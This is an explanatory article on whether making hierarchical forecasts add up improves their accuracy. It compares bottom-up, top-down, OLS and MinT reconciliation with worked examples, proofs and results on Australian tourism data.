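# Does making forecasts add up improve their accuracy? Additivity constraints between parent and child series

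## What it means for forecasts to add up

Many quantities that people forecast are totals of other quantities. A country's tourism is the sum of its regions' tourism, and a retail chain's sales are the sum of its stores' sales. The total is a *parent series*, its parts are *child series*, and together they form a *hierarchy*, which has two or more levels. When forecasters predict a parent and its children separately, the child forecasts usually don't sum to the parent forecast, but several methods can make them do so. Whether this improves accuracy is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

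Researchers in this field often use data on Australian domestic tourism. The data count visitor nights, the nights that Australians spend away from home, and come from a telephone survey of about 120,000 residents a year. *Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) uses a version that splits one national series into seven states and territories, then 27 zones, then 77 regions, for a total of 112 monthly series from 1998 to 2019. Victoria's series is a child of the national series and a parent of the series for Victoria's zones. Each parent's figure is the sum of its children's figures, so the data add up exactly in every month.

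### Why separate forecasts disagree

Suppose a forecaster fits a model to each of the 112 series separately and ignores the sums. The results are *base forecasts*, as the term is used in *Mapping matrices*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook. The *gap* is the parent's base forecast minus the sum of its children's, and it is almost never zero. *Base and coherent forecasts*, a draft chapter of the same textbook, gives an exception in which every forecast repeats the last observed value of its series, so the forecasts add up because those values did. That no longer holds once the forecaster fits a different model to each series.

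One reason forecasts may not add up is that the child series follow different patterns. In an example from *Forecasting hierarchies*, a chapter on demand forecasting, one product's sales trend upward, another's rise and fall with the seasons, and a third's fluctuate around a constant level. A model for the total has to detect the trend and the seasonality through the noise of all three products, and it can easily miss a pattern that is plain in a single product's sales.

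The gap can remain even when the modelling is good. Nguyen and colleagues construct an artificial hierarchy in which two children follow a hidden common factor, each with its own noise. They forecast each series from its own past, using the correct model and parameters. The parent's forecast puts a weight of 0.36 on its latest observation, and each child's forecast puts a weight of 0.27 on its own. If both children's latest observations are one unit higher, the parent's is two units higher and its forecast rises by 0.72. The children's forecasts together rise by only 0.54, so the gap widens by 0.18. The parent's forecast responds more strongly because the children's noise partly cancels in the total, which makes a rise in the total better evidence that the common factor has risen than a rise in one child.

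Each of these forecasts is correct given the history it uses, and they disagree because those histories differ. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that forecasts would add up without adjustment if each were the true expected value given the same information. A gap therefore means that the forecasts use different information, that some of the models are wrong, or, as is nearly always the case with real data, both.

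### The constraint in symbols

The smallest interesting hierarchy is a country with two regions, North and South. Write **b** for the two regional values and **y** for all three values, with the country first. Then

$$
\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{S}\mathbf{b}, \qquad
\begin{bmatrix} y_{\text{country}} \\ y_{\text{North}} \\ y_{\text{South}} \end{bmatrix}
=
\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}
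\begin{bmatrix} b_{\text{North}} \\ b_{\text{South}} \end{bmatrix}.
$$

The top row of **S** adds the regions together and the other two rows copy them. Larger hierarchies work the same way, with one row for every series and one column for every bottom-level series. For the Australian data, **S** has 112 rows and 77 columns.

Forecasts are *coherent* if every parent equals the sum of its children, that is, if they equal **S** times some set of bottom-level numbers. In the two-region case, any two of the three forecasts determine the third, so the coherent forecasts form a plane in three-dimensional space. The actual values always lie on that plane, and the base forecasts usually lie off it.

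### Four ways to close a gap of ten

Suppose the base forecasts, in thousands of visitor nights, are 100 for the country, 55 for North and 35 for South. The regional forecasts sum to 90, so the gap between them and the national forecast is 10.

A *bottom-up* forecaster ignores the 100 and adds the regional forecasts, 55 and 35, to get a total of 90. A *top-down* forecaster keeps the 100 and splits it between the regions. The split can follow historical shares, so if North has had 60% of the nights, the regions get 60 and 40. Historical shares become outdated, however, and according to OTexts' *Single level approaches* they tend to give less accurate forecasts at the lower levels than bottom-up does. The split can instead follow the regional base forecasts, 55 to 35, which gives 61.11 and 38.89.

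Both approaches take the overall level from one tier of the hierarchy. Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Reconciliation in R*, describe this as their main limitation, since the other tiers may hold useful information. *Reconciliation* starts from base forecasts for every series and adjusts them until they are coherent. The simplest version is *OLS reconciliation* (for ordinary least squares), due to Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*. It moves the base forecasts to the nearest coherent set, where "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared adjustments, with all series weighted equally. The formula is

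$$
\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{S}(\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{S})^{-1}\mathbf{S}'\hat{\mathbf{y}},
$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ holds the base forecasts and $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$ the coherent ones. With two children, each series moves by a third of the gap. The country comes down by 3.33 and each region goes up by 3.33, giving 96.67, 58.33 and 38.33. The squared adjustments sum to 33.3, against 52.5 for the proportional top-down split and 100 for bottom-up.

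A weighted average of two forecasts for each series gives the same numbers. North's *direct forecast* is its own, 55. Its *indirect forecast* is calculated from the other series: the country's 100 minus South's 35, or 65. Two thirds of 55 plus one third of 65 is 58.33. For the country, the direct forecast is 100 and the indirect forecast is 55 plus 35, or 90, so the same weights give 96.67.

When a parent has *n* children, OLS reconciliation moves each series by the gap between the parent's forecast and the sum of the children's, divided by *n* + 1. The weights depend only on the shape of the hierarchy, which Hyndman and colleagues call surprising. A parent with 77 children would move by only 1/78 of the gap. Because every child moves by the same absolute amount, a series with small values changes proportionally more than one with large values, and its forecast can even fall below zero.

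OLS reconciliation also moves a reliable forecast as far as an unreliable one. *MinT* (minimum trace reconciliation) weights the adjustment by the variances and correlations of past forecast errors. Suppose the error variances have been 4 for the country, 4 for North and 2 for South, and the errors are uncorrelated. MinT then divides the gap in the ratio 4:4:2, and the forecasts become 96, 59 and 37.

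All of this happens after the models have produced their forecasts. A forecaster can instead build the constraint into a model's training. If the model produces only the regional forecasts and multiplies them by **S**, additivity is a *hard constraint*, and the forecasts always add up. Additivity is a *soft constraint* if training instead adds a penalty that grows with the gap between the parent forecast and the sum of its children. The model can then depart from additivity where doing so improves the fit to the data by more than the penalty.

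Statisticians used this arithmetic before forecasters did. National accounts must balance, but because of measurement error the raw figures do so only after statisticians insert a residual item, according to the Bank of England paper *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts*. In *The Precision of National Income Estimates*, Stone, Champernowne and Meade (1942) introduced a technique for adjusting the figures themselves. Hyndman and colleagues (2011) acknowledged the similarity when they proposed OLS reconciliation for forecasts. Nguyen and colleagues stress one large difference between the two uses. Nobody ever learns the true value of a component of the national accounts, whereas forecasts can be compared with outcomes to check whether the adjustment helped.

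### What the constraint contributes

Machine-learning researchers use the term *inductive bias* for a restriction on the answers a method may give, set before the outcome is known. Additivity is one such restriction, because it rules out every forecast off the plane. A restriction like this helps if it is true and informative. Requiring that North always get half the nights would be informative, but it would harm the forecasts because it is false. Requiring that visitor nights never be negative would impose something true, but it would rule out almost nothing that a sensible model would predict.

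Additivity is true by construction in the tourism data. Other series may add up only approximately. Their *discrepancy*, the actual parent minus the sum of the actual children, is then nonzero, and imposing additivity carries a risk. How informative the constraint is depends on the gap between the parent's base forecast and the sum of the children's. If the gap is zero, the constraint changes nothing. If the gap is 10 and the actual values must add up, the forecaster knows before the outcome that the three base forecasts cannot all be right and that the sizes of their errors sum to at least 10.

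The forecaster does not know where the error lies. Bottom-up forecasting in effect assumes that it is all in the country's forecast, while top-down forecasting assumes that it is all in the regions' forecasts. OLS reconciliation spreads it equally across the forecasts.

### Consistency and accuracy

Coherent forecasts are worth having even if they are no more accurate than the ones they replace, because they keep plans within a business consistent. A co-author of the 2010 paper worked for a maker of disposable tableware that wanted forecasts of all its paper plates, of each type of plate, and of each type at each outlet. If the factory plans for 100 pallets while the outlets plan for 90, ten pallets will be left over.

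But coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Forecasts of zero for every series, for example, are coherent. In *Joint Bottom-Up Method for Probabilistic Forecasting of Hierarchical Time Series*, Bertani, Jensen and Satopää (2025) list accuracy and coherence as separate requirements for good decisions. In their review *Forecast Reconciliation*, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) also separate the two, writing that reconciliation methods ensure coherence and "can also improve forecast accuracy". Reconciliation ensures coherence by definition, but the claim that it can improve accuracy needs evidence.

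The usual measure of accuracy is *mean squared error*, the average of the squared forecast errors. Because the errors are squared, one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. The *total squared error* is the sum of the squared errors over all the series in a hierarchy. The table below scores the forecasts for the country and its two regions against two invented outcomes. In outcome A, the actual values are 100, 60 and 40, so the country's base forecast is exactly right. In outcome B, they are 92, 54 and 38, so most of the error is in the country's forecast.

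| Forecasts | Country | North | South | Total squared error, outcome A | Total squared error, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 55 | 35 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Bottom-up | 90 | 55 | 35 | 150.0 | 14.0 |
| Top-down, proportional to base forecasts | 100 | 61.11 | 38.89 | 2.5 | 115.4 |
| OLS reconciliation | 96.67 | 58.33 | 38.33 | 16.7 | 40.7 |

Top-down is easily the most accurate method in outcome A, and bottom-up is in outcome B, but each does worse than the base forecasts in the other outcome. OLS reconciliation is never the most accurate, but it is the only method that beats the base forecasts in both outcomes, and geometry guarantees this whenever the actual values add up. The guarantee applies only to the total squared error across all series, so individual forecasts can get worse. In outcome A, OLS reconciliation changes the country's forecast from exactly right to 3.33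 off, and in outcome B it raises the squared error for North from 1 to nearly 19.

A single score for a whole hierarchy can be misleading, especially when the series differ greatly in size. Hyndman and colleagues ran a simulation with 15 series on four levels, in which the typical error of the reconciled forecasts was about 59 for the top series and between 11 and 13 for each of the eight bottom series. When the errors are squared and added up, the top series accounts for about two fifths of the total, and the eight bottom series together account for about an eighth. A method could therefore make every bottom-level forecast noticeably worse and still improve the overall score if it improved the top-level forecast enough.

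Average percentage errors instead give more weight to small, noisy series, which tend to have large percentage errors. Hyndman and colleagues also ran a *backtest* on Australian tourism, making forecasts at past dates with only the data available then and scoring them on what followed. The three methods nearly tied for the national total, with average percentage errors of 6.69% for top-down, 6.71% for OLS reconciliation and 6.88% for bottom-up. For tourism by purpose of travel, OLS reconciliation had the lowest error, at 12.17%. At the bottom level, which separates each state's capital city from the rest of the state for each purpose of travel, bottom-up had an error of 41.68%, against 45.22% for OLS reconciliation and 50.48% for top-down. Each method was the most accurate at some level of the hierarchy, so which one is best depends on the level.

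## Theory: what a true constraint guarantees

### The best possible forecasts already add up

If accuracy is measured by squared error, the best forecast of a series is its *conditional expectation*, which is its expected value given what the forecaster knows. When child series add up to their parent, their conditional expectations add up to the parent's. Suppose a country has two regions, North and South, and there is an even chance that North hosts a festival next month. With the festival, North gets 70 thousand visitor nights and South gets 30 thousand, for a national total of 100 thousand. Without it, they get 50 and 40 thousand, for a total of 90 thousand. The expected values are 60 thousand for North, 35 thousand for South and 95 thousand for the country, so the regional figures sum to the national one.

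Nguyen and colleagues prove this for any hierarchy in one line. Since **y** = **Sb** in every possible outcome, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values,

$$
E(\mathbf{y} \mid \Omega) = \mathbf{S}\,E(\mathbf{b} \mid \Omega),
$$

where Ω is any set of information. Ω can be rich or poor, as long as it is the same for every series. (Squared error matters here: the median, which minimises absolute error, generally doesn't add up.)

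So base forecasts of 100, 55 and 35 cannot all be the best that the combined information allows. Each may still be the best that its own series' history allows, as in the artificial hierarchy with a hidden common factor. But forecasts that add up need not be the best that the combined information allows. Nguyen and colleagues show that if every series is fitted by least-squares regression on the same predictors, the forecasts add up exactly, even if the predictors are useless.

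So a forecaster who already had the conditional expectations would gain nothing from the constraint. It helps only with forecasts that differ from them, as nearly all do in practice.

### Why the nearest coherent forecasts are closer to the truth

Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021) proved in *Forecast reconciliation: A geometric view with new insights on bias correction* that moving forecasts to the nearest coherent set, as OLS reconciliation does, cannot increase the error, whatever the outcome. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025) point out in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation* that the proof needs only Pythagoras' theorem.

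Take the two-region example again. OLS reconciliation lowers the country's forecast by 3.33 and raises each region's by 3.33. Now consider the step from the reconciled forecasts to the actual values. Both are coherent, so in this second step the country's change must equal the sum of the regions' changes. Multiply the two steps together series by series and add up the products:

$$
-3.33\,(\Delta_{\text{North}} + \Delta_{\text{South}}) + 3.33\,\Delta_{\text{North}} + 3.33\,\Delta_{\text{South}} = 0.
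$$

When the products of two steps sum to zero, the steps are at right angles. The base forecasts, the reconciled forecasts and the actual values are then the corners of a right-angled triangle, and its longest side runs from the base forecasts to the actual values. By Pythagoras,

$$
\underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}} \rVert^2}_{\text{error before}} = \underbrace{\lVert \tilde{\mathbf{y}}-\hat{\mathbf{y}} \rVert^2}_{\text{adjustment}} + \underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{y}-\tilde{\mathbf{y}} \rVert^2}_{\text{error after}},
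$$

where the double bars with the exponent stand for a sum of squares over all the series. The adjustment is never negative, so the error after reconciliation is never larger than the error before.

Suppose the actual values turn out to be 96, 60 and 36.

| Series | Actual value | Base forecast | Squared error | OLS forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 96 | 100 | 16 | 96.67 | 0.44 |
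| North | 60 | 55 | 25 | 58.33 | 2.78 |
| South | 36 | 35 | 1 | 38.33 | 5.44 |
| Total | | | 42 | | 8.67 |

The total squared error falls by 33.33, which is exactly the sum of the squared adjustments. In outcomes A and B, the two invented outcomes considered earlier, it fell by the same amount. With one parent and *n* children, each of the *n* + 1 series moves by the gap divided by *n* + 1, so the reduction is

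$$
(n+1)\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{n+1}\right)^2 = \frac{\text{gap}^2}{n+1}.
$$

This formula doesn't depend on the outcome, so the forecaster can calculate the improvement when making the forecast. The result holds however the forecasts were produced, even if they are biased or just guesses.

The squared error of South's forecast nevertheless rose from 1 to 5.44. A forecast improves only if the actual value is closer to the new forecast than to the old one. South's actual value was 36, which is on the old forecast's side of the midpoint, 36.67.

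The argument also holds for hierarchies with several levels. The Australian data have 35 parents, and so 35 gaps, but the same triangle applies. The total squared error falls by the sum of the squared adjustments. The proof requires the coherent values to form a flat surface, which addition guarantees. An unemployment rate, however, is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, and forecasts that respect this ratio lie on a curved surface. Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, show that moving to the nearest point of a curved surface can increase the error. If the whole surface bends away from the base forecasts, the move still reduces the error whatever the outcome. Otherwise, their guarantee covers only outcomes within a certain distance of the reconciled forecasts, and that distance grows as the surface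 gets flatter.

### Reconciliation as a game

Asking which coherent forecasts are safest leads to the same adjustment. Van Erven and Cugliari's *Game-Theoretically Optimal Reconciliation of Contemporaneous Hierarchical Time Series Forecasts* (2015) splits the task into two steps. The forecaster first makes the best forecasts possible, ignoring whether they add up, and then reconciles them. The paper treats reconciliation as a game in which the forecaster chooses coherent forecasts and an opponent then chooses the coherent outcome that makes them perform worst compared with the base forecasts.

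If the score is total squared error, the forecaster should choose the OLS forecasts, which beat the base forecasts by 33.33 whatever outcome the opponent picks. With any other choice, the opponent can pick an outcome where the gain is smaller or becomes a loss. For example, the proportional top-down forecasts of 100, 61.11 and 38.89 score 115.4 on outcome B, which is worse than the base forecasts' 74. The opponent can make this gap as large as it likes by picking outcomes further in the same direction.

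Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, gives an algebraic version of this point. Among linear methods that leave forecasts unchanged if they already add up, only OLS reconciliation can never increase the total squared error. Bottom-up can multiply it by as much as *n* + 1 when there are *n* children. With two children, it can therefore triple the error, as it did in outcome A, where the total rose from 50 to 150.

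Van Erven and Cugliari's version is more general than OLS reconciliation because the forecaster can weight some series more heavily in the score. It doesn't require unbiased base forecasts or a record of past errors. But according to Wickramasuriya, it usually has no explicit formula, so the forecaster has to run a general-purpose optimisation program, which can be a problem for large hierarchies.

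### MinT and the record of past errors

Playing safe against every outcome has a cost, because it ignores what the forecaster knows about which forecasts tend to be wrong. MinT, introduced by Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Through Trace Minimization*, uses that knowledge. Its formula is

$$
\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{S}(\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{W}^{-1}\mathbf{S})^{-1}\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{W}^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{y}},
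$$

where **W** is the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors, with each series' error variance on the diagonal and the covariances between series elsewhere. If all the variances are equal and all the covariances are zero, **W** cancels out and the formula is the one for OLS reconciliation. The *trace* of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. MinT minimises the trace of the covariance matrix of the reconciled errors, which is the sum of their variances, among linear methods that leave coherent forecasts unchanged.

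MinT also moves the forecasts to the nearest coherent set, but it measures distance differently. It minimises

$$
(\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{y}})'\,\mathbf{W}^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{y}})
$$

over all coherent **z**. If the errors are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the squared adjustments, each divided by that series' error variance, so moving a reliable forecast costs more than moving an unreliable one. With the earlier variances of 4 for the country, 4 for North and 2 for South, MinT moves the three forecasts by 4, 4 and 2, at a cost of 16/4 + 16/4 + 4/2 = 10. The OLS adjustments would cost 11.1.

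A second way of writing the formula makes it easier to see why MinT works. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2023), in *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series*, express it through the constraint instead of through **S**:

$$
\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \hat{\mathbf{y}} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{C}'(\mathbf{C}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{C}')^{-1}\mathbf{C}\hat{\mathbf{y}}.
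$$

In the two-region case, **C** is the row (1, −1, −1), and **C**ŷ is the national forecast minus the two regional ones, which is the gap. Because the actual values add up, the gap is also equal to the country's error minus the two regions' errors, counting an error as forecast minus actual value. For each series the formula then reduces to

$$
\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e_i, \text{gap})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap})}\times \text{gap},
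$$

where $e_i$ is the error of that series' base forecast. The fraction is a regression coefficient. The forecaster can see the gap but can't yet see the errors, and MinT uses the first to predict the second and subtracts the prediction.

If the base forecasts are unbiased and **W** is known, subtracting the best linear prediction of an error cannot make the error larger on average. The mean squared error of each series falls by

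$$
\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e_i, \text{gap})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap})},
$$

which is never negative. In the example the variance of the gap is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, so the mean squared errors fall from 4, 4 and 2 to 2.4, 2.4 and 1.6.

Wickramasuriya proves the result for hierarchies of any shape. The proof shows that the covariance matrix of the base errors minus that of the MinT errors is positive semi-definite, so no diagonal entry is negative. Each diagonal entry is the reduction in one series' mean squared error, so no series gets worse on average. The same argument shows that MinT is at least as accurate on average as OLS reconciliation for every series.

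With variances of 4, 4 and 2, the advantage over OLS is small, because OLS already reduces the mean squared errors to 2.44, 2.44 and 1.78. The advantage is much larger if one series is far easier to forecast than the others. The next table gives the mean squared errors when South's variance is 0.2 instead of 2 and the errors are again uncorrelated.

| Forecasts | Country | North | South | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
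| Base | 4.000 | 4.000 | 0.200 | 8.200 |
| OLS reconciliation | 2.244 | 2.244 | 0.978 | 5.467 |
| MinT | 2.049 | 2.049 | 0.195 | 4.293 |

OLS reconciliation still lowers the sum, as it must, but it makes South's mean squared error almost five times as large because it adjusts South's very good forecast as much as it adjusts the two mediocre ones. MinT hardly changes South's forecast.

Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2025) note in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation* that the MinT solution is the same for any positive weighting of the series' errors. This is because MinT is best for every series at once. A tourism board that cares mostly about South should therefore make the same adjustment as one that cares mostly about the national total.

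These results depend on the two assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues call the kind of unbiasedness that the MinT derivation requires "a very strong requirement". *Modeling the uncertainty on the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) stresses that MinT is optimal only if the covariance matrix is known, but in practice forecasters estimate it.

MinT is not the best possible way to use a set of base forecasts. Wickramasuriya also proves that a method that drops the requirement to leave coherent forecasts unchanged has mean squared errors at least as low as MinT's for every series, if the forecaster knows the quantities the method depends on. Such a method can change forecasts that already add up, so its extra accuracy must come from combining the information in the forecasts and can't be credited to additivity.

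### Every outcome, or the average outcome

OLS reconciliation lowers the total squared error in every outcome where the original forecasts don't add up, but it can make the forecasts for a single series less accurate, even on average. MinT doesn't make the forecasts for any series less accurate on average, but it can raise the total squared error in a particular outcome.

For an example of the latter, keep the variances at 4, 4 and 2, so that the MinT forecasts are 96, 59 and 37, and suppose the actual values are 106, 59 and 47. The total squared error is 196 for the base forecasts, 162.7 for OLS and 200 for MinT. MinT lowered the country's forecast from 100 to 96, but the actual value was 106.

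MinT does have its own guarantee for every outcome, but it applies to a different score. Aikawa and colleagues state that MinT never increases the squared error when the errors are weighted by the inverse of **W**. In the example, this weighted error falls from 85 to 75. The guarantee again follows from Pythagoras' theorem, applied in the stretched space where MinT measures distances. Its value depends on whether anyone would choose to score forecasts this way. A business that loses money in proportion to plain squared error would have been better off with the base forecasts in this example.

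The outcome above is extreme because South's actual value is more than eight standard deviations from its forecast. The gap of 10 was also unusually large, and when the gap is small, ordinary errors are enough for MinT to raise the total squared error. If the errors are normally distributed with the assumed variances, this happens about 13% of the time. With these variances, the total can rise by at most 8%. MinT seems better for a forecaster who makes the same kind of forecast every month and has a reliable estimate of **W**. OLS reconciliation is better for someone who has no track record to estimate **W** from, or who would find a single bad month hard to explain.

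### What the theorems leave open

None of these results shows how large the improvement will be relative to the errors that remain. In the first example, OLS reconciliation removed 33.33 of the total squared error of 42, or 79%. If unexpected rain had also reduced visitor nights in North by 10 thousand, the actual values would have been 86, 50 and 36. The total squared error of the base forecasts would then have been 222, and the same reduction of 33.33 would have been only 15% of it.

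The rain does not affect the gap, and neither do surprises in general. The error of a base forecast has two parts: the difference between the forecast and the conditional expectation, and the difference between the conditional expectation and the actual value, which is the surprise. Conditional expectations add up and so do actual values, so surprises also add up, and the gap comes entirely from the first part. Reconciliation therefore cannot correct for surprises, however large they are.

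Wickramasuriya shows that the surprises also drop out of MinT's weights. A worked example in *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) happens to illustrate this. The base forecasts are 8.7 for a parent and 5.6 and 1.5 for its children, which leaves a gap of 1.6. The assumed covariance matrix is a mixture of two components. In the first, the parent's error always equals the sum of the children's errors, as it would for surprises. In the second, the errors are uncorrelated, with variances in the ratio 16.6 to 9 to 4. MinT lowers the parent by 0.90 and raises the children by 0.49 and 0.22. This divides the gap in the same ratio as the second component's variances, so the first component has no effect. OLS would have moved each forecast by 0.53.

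The reduction in error also depends on the shape of the hierarchy. Suppose the base errors average zero and are uncorrelated across series. For a parent with *n* children, the expected squared gap then equals the expected total squared error, and OLS reconciliation removes 1/(*n* + 1) of that error, which is a third with two children but little more than 1% with 77. Intermediate levels help because they add constraints. The Australian hierarchy has 35 constraints on 112 series, so OLS would remove 35/112 of the expected total squared error, or 31%, if the errors also had equal variances. Real errors have unequal variances and are correlated across series, because a national forecast usually has much larger errors than a regional one and a surprise in one region also affects the errors of its parents.

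The gain from reconciliation also depends on how good the base forecasts were. As they get closer to the conditional expectations, the gap shrinks towards zero, and so does the gain. A large improvement can therefore be a sign that the base forecasts were poor.

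## Theory: where the guarantee stops

### Estimating the weights

MinT's guarantee for every series assumes that the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors is known, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate it from past errors. For a hierarchy of *m* series, the matrix has *m*(*m* + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 6 for a country with two regions and 6,328 for the 112 Australian tourism series. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the tourism matrix from 120 months at a time.

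Nguyen and colleagues show that MinT with a covariance matrix calculated directly from past errors is the same as regressing each series' past errors on the past gaps. The tourism hierarchy has 35 gaps, so each series needs 35 coefficients, and the forecasts don't depend on each of the matrix's 6,328 entries separately.

This makes the cost of estimation easy to calculate. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, average zero and are independent from month to month. By a standard result for regression, estimating *k* coefficients from *T* months multiplies the mean squared error that perfect weights would leave by

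$$
1 + \frac{k}{T-k-1}.
$$

With 35 coefficients and 120 months, the factor is 1.42. The forecast for a series then improves only if perfect weights would have removed at least 29% of its mean squared error.

A country with two regions has only one gap, but surprises can still make estimating the weights add more error than MinT removes. Suppose the earlier variances of 4 for the country, 4 for North and 2 for South describe only how far the base forecasts stray from the conditional expectations. If independent surprises add a variance of 50 in each region, they add 100 for the country, and the mean squared errors of the base forecasts sum to 210. Surprises don't affect the gap, so MinT with known weights still lowers the sum by 3.6.

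Surprises affect the estimated weights because, over a short record, they correlate with the gap by chance. With four years of monthly errors, the country's share of the gap, which should be 0.4, has a standard error of nearly 0.5. Estimating the weights then adds 4.5 to the sum of the mean squared errors, which turns a gain of 3.6 into a loss of 0.9. OLS reconciliation, which doesn't estimate weights, gains 3.3.

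Poorly estimated shares also make the worst case worse. For a parent with *n* children, let $w_i$ be the share of the gap that each series absorbs, with the shares summing to 1. Reconciliation can multiply the total squared error by at most

$$
(n+1)\sum_i w_i^2.
$$

The factor is exactly 1 for equal shares, which is the OLS guarantee, and 1.08 for shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. But estimated shares can fall below 0 or above 1. If the country's share is one standard error too high, at 0.87, and the regions' shares are 0.165 and −0.035, the factor is about 2.4. The square root of this factor is the *largest singular value* of the matrix that turns base forecasts into reconciled ones. It is 1 for OLS, which moves forecasts to the coherent plane at a right angle, and more than 1 for every *oblique projection*, which moves them at a slant.

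Wickramasuriya's simulation with 43 series shows how much of MinT's apparent gain can come from fitting noise. With 100 observations and no negative correlations between the errors, MinT cut the overall mean squared error by 61% on the data used to estimate the weights, but by only 15% on the next observation. With 300 observations, the reduction on the next observation rose to about 20%.

Pritularga, Svetunkov and Kourentzes (2021), in *Stochastic coherency in forecast reconciliation*, trace how uncertainty about the models passes into the covariance matrix, then into the weights and finally into the reconciled forecasts. When they reconciled forecasts of accident and emergency admissions at a UK hospital, accuracy improved on average but the errors became more variable. They suggest that some users may prefer the steadier errors of the unreconciled forecasts.

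### Simpler weights

The usual remedy is to estimate less of the covariance matrix. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five common choices for this matrix. The table shows how four of them would split a gap of 10 in the example with surprises.

| Weights | Assumption about the errors | Entries to estimate for 112 series | Country, North, South |
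|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | Equal variances, no correlation | 0 | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 |
| Structural scaling | Variance proportional to the number of bottom-level series in the total, no correlation | 0 | 5.00, 2.50, 2.50 |
| Variance scaling | Different variances, no correlation | 112 | 4.95, 2.57, 2.48 |
| Full covariance matrix, if known | Any variances and correlations | 6,328 | 4.00, 4.00, 2.00 |

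The fifth choice, *shrinkage*, is a compromise between the last two rows. It multiplies every estimated covariance by the same number between 0 and 1 and leaves the variances unchanged. In Wickramasuriya's simulation with 100 observations, it raised the improvement on new data from 15% to 17%.

A less obvious drawback of variance scaling is that it can't distinguish a series that is hard to predict from one with a bad forecast, because it leaves out the covariances that cancel surprises out of MinT's weights. This hardly matters in the example, where variance scaling still gains 3.3. But when surprises are large and independent across many children, the parent's error variance is close to the sum of the children's. Variance scaling then moves the parent's forecast by about half the gap, however good that forecast is, whereas OLS would hardly move it. This may partly explain why, in a backtest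 by Nguyen and colleagues, variance scaling raised the mean squared error of the national tourism forecast by 28%, while OLS raised it by less than 1%.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying shrinkage to the regressions instead. For the tourism data, this means stabilising a 35-by-35 matrix of gaps rather than a 112-by-112 matrix of errors. Aikawa and colleagues define a set of covariance matrices that plausibly includes the true one, and account for this uncertainty when choosing the weights.

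None of these choices has MinT's guarantee for every series, though OLS keeps its own for the total squared error.

### Biased base forecasts

MinT also requires unbiased base forecasts, meaning that each forecast's expected error must be zero given the history of every series in the hierarchy. A forecast based only on its own series' history usually does not meet this condition, even if its errors average zero over time. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the exception is a hierarchy in which no series helps to predict another, which they consider very unlikely in real data.

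Bias in the everyday sense is a tendency to forecast too high or too low. Suppose the national forecast is 10 too high on average and the two regional forecasts are unbiased. The gap between the national forecast and the sum of the regional forecasts is then 10 on average. OLS reconciliation leaves the national forecast 6.67 too high and makes each regional forecast 3.33 too high. The sum of the squared biases falls from 100 to 66.7, even though both regional forecasts are now biased.

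If every forecast is 10% too low, reconciliation can't help. The errors add up just as the data do, so they create no gap between the parent forecast and the sum of the child forecasts.

A forecaster with a record of past errors can deal with both cases by correcting the bias before reconciling, for example by subtracting each series' average past error. Panagiotelis and colleagues recommend this order. According to Wickramasuriya, they also found that when the correction took the wrong form, reconciling afterwards could limit the damage.

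Ben Taieb and Koo (2019), in *Regularized Regression for Hierarchical Forecasting Without Unbiasedness Conditions*, drop the unbiasedness requirement. Their *empirical risk* approach looks for the coherent combination of base forecasts that would have had the smallest squared error on past data. In effect, it regresses each bottom-level series on all the base forecasts and adds up the results. A forecast that is always 10% too low can get a larger coefficient, and the method can reduce variance by allowing a little bias.

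This approach also requires estimating far more coefficients. Each tourism series now needs 112 instead of 35, still from 120 months of data, and the formula for how much estimation inflates the error gives a factor of 17 instead of 1.42. Nguyen and colleagues tried a close relative of this approach without any safeguard against overfitting. One month ahead, its mean squared error was 5.6 times that of base forecasts from ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and errors, and 10.4 times that of base forecasts from exponential smoothing, which gives older observations steadily less weight. Overfitting was milder in Wickramasuriya's simulation with 100 observations, where the error fell by 88% on the data used for fitting but rose by 9% on new data.

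Ben Taieb and Koo therefore include regularisation, which restrains the coefficients. Nguyen and colleagues regularise with *ridge regression*, which pulls all the coefficients towards zero. They prove that the forecasts still add up if every series has the same predictors and the same penalty.

### Can top-down forecasts be unbiased?

Many papers on hierarchical forecasting state that top-down forecasts can never be unbiased, even if the base forecasts are. Nguyen and colleagues disprove this with an artificial hierarchy in which two children follow a hidden common factor. Each child's expected value is 1 + 0.8*f*, where *f* is the expected value of the factor, and the parent's is 2 + 1.6*f*. If the parent's forecast is unbiased, giving half of it to each child produces unbiased forecasts for all three series.

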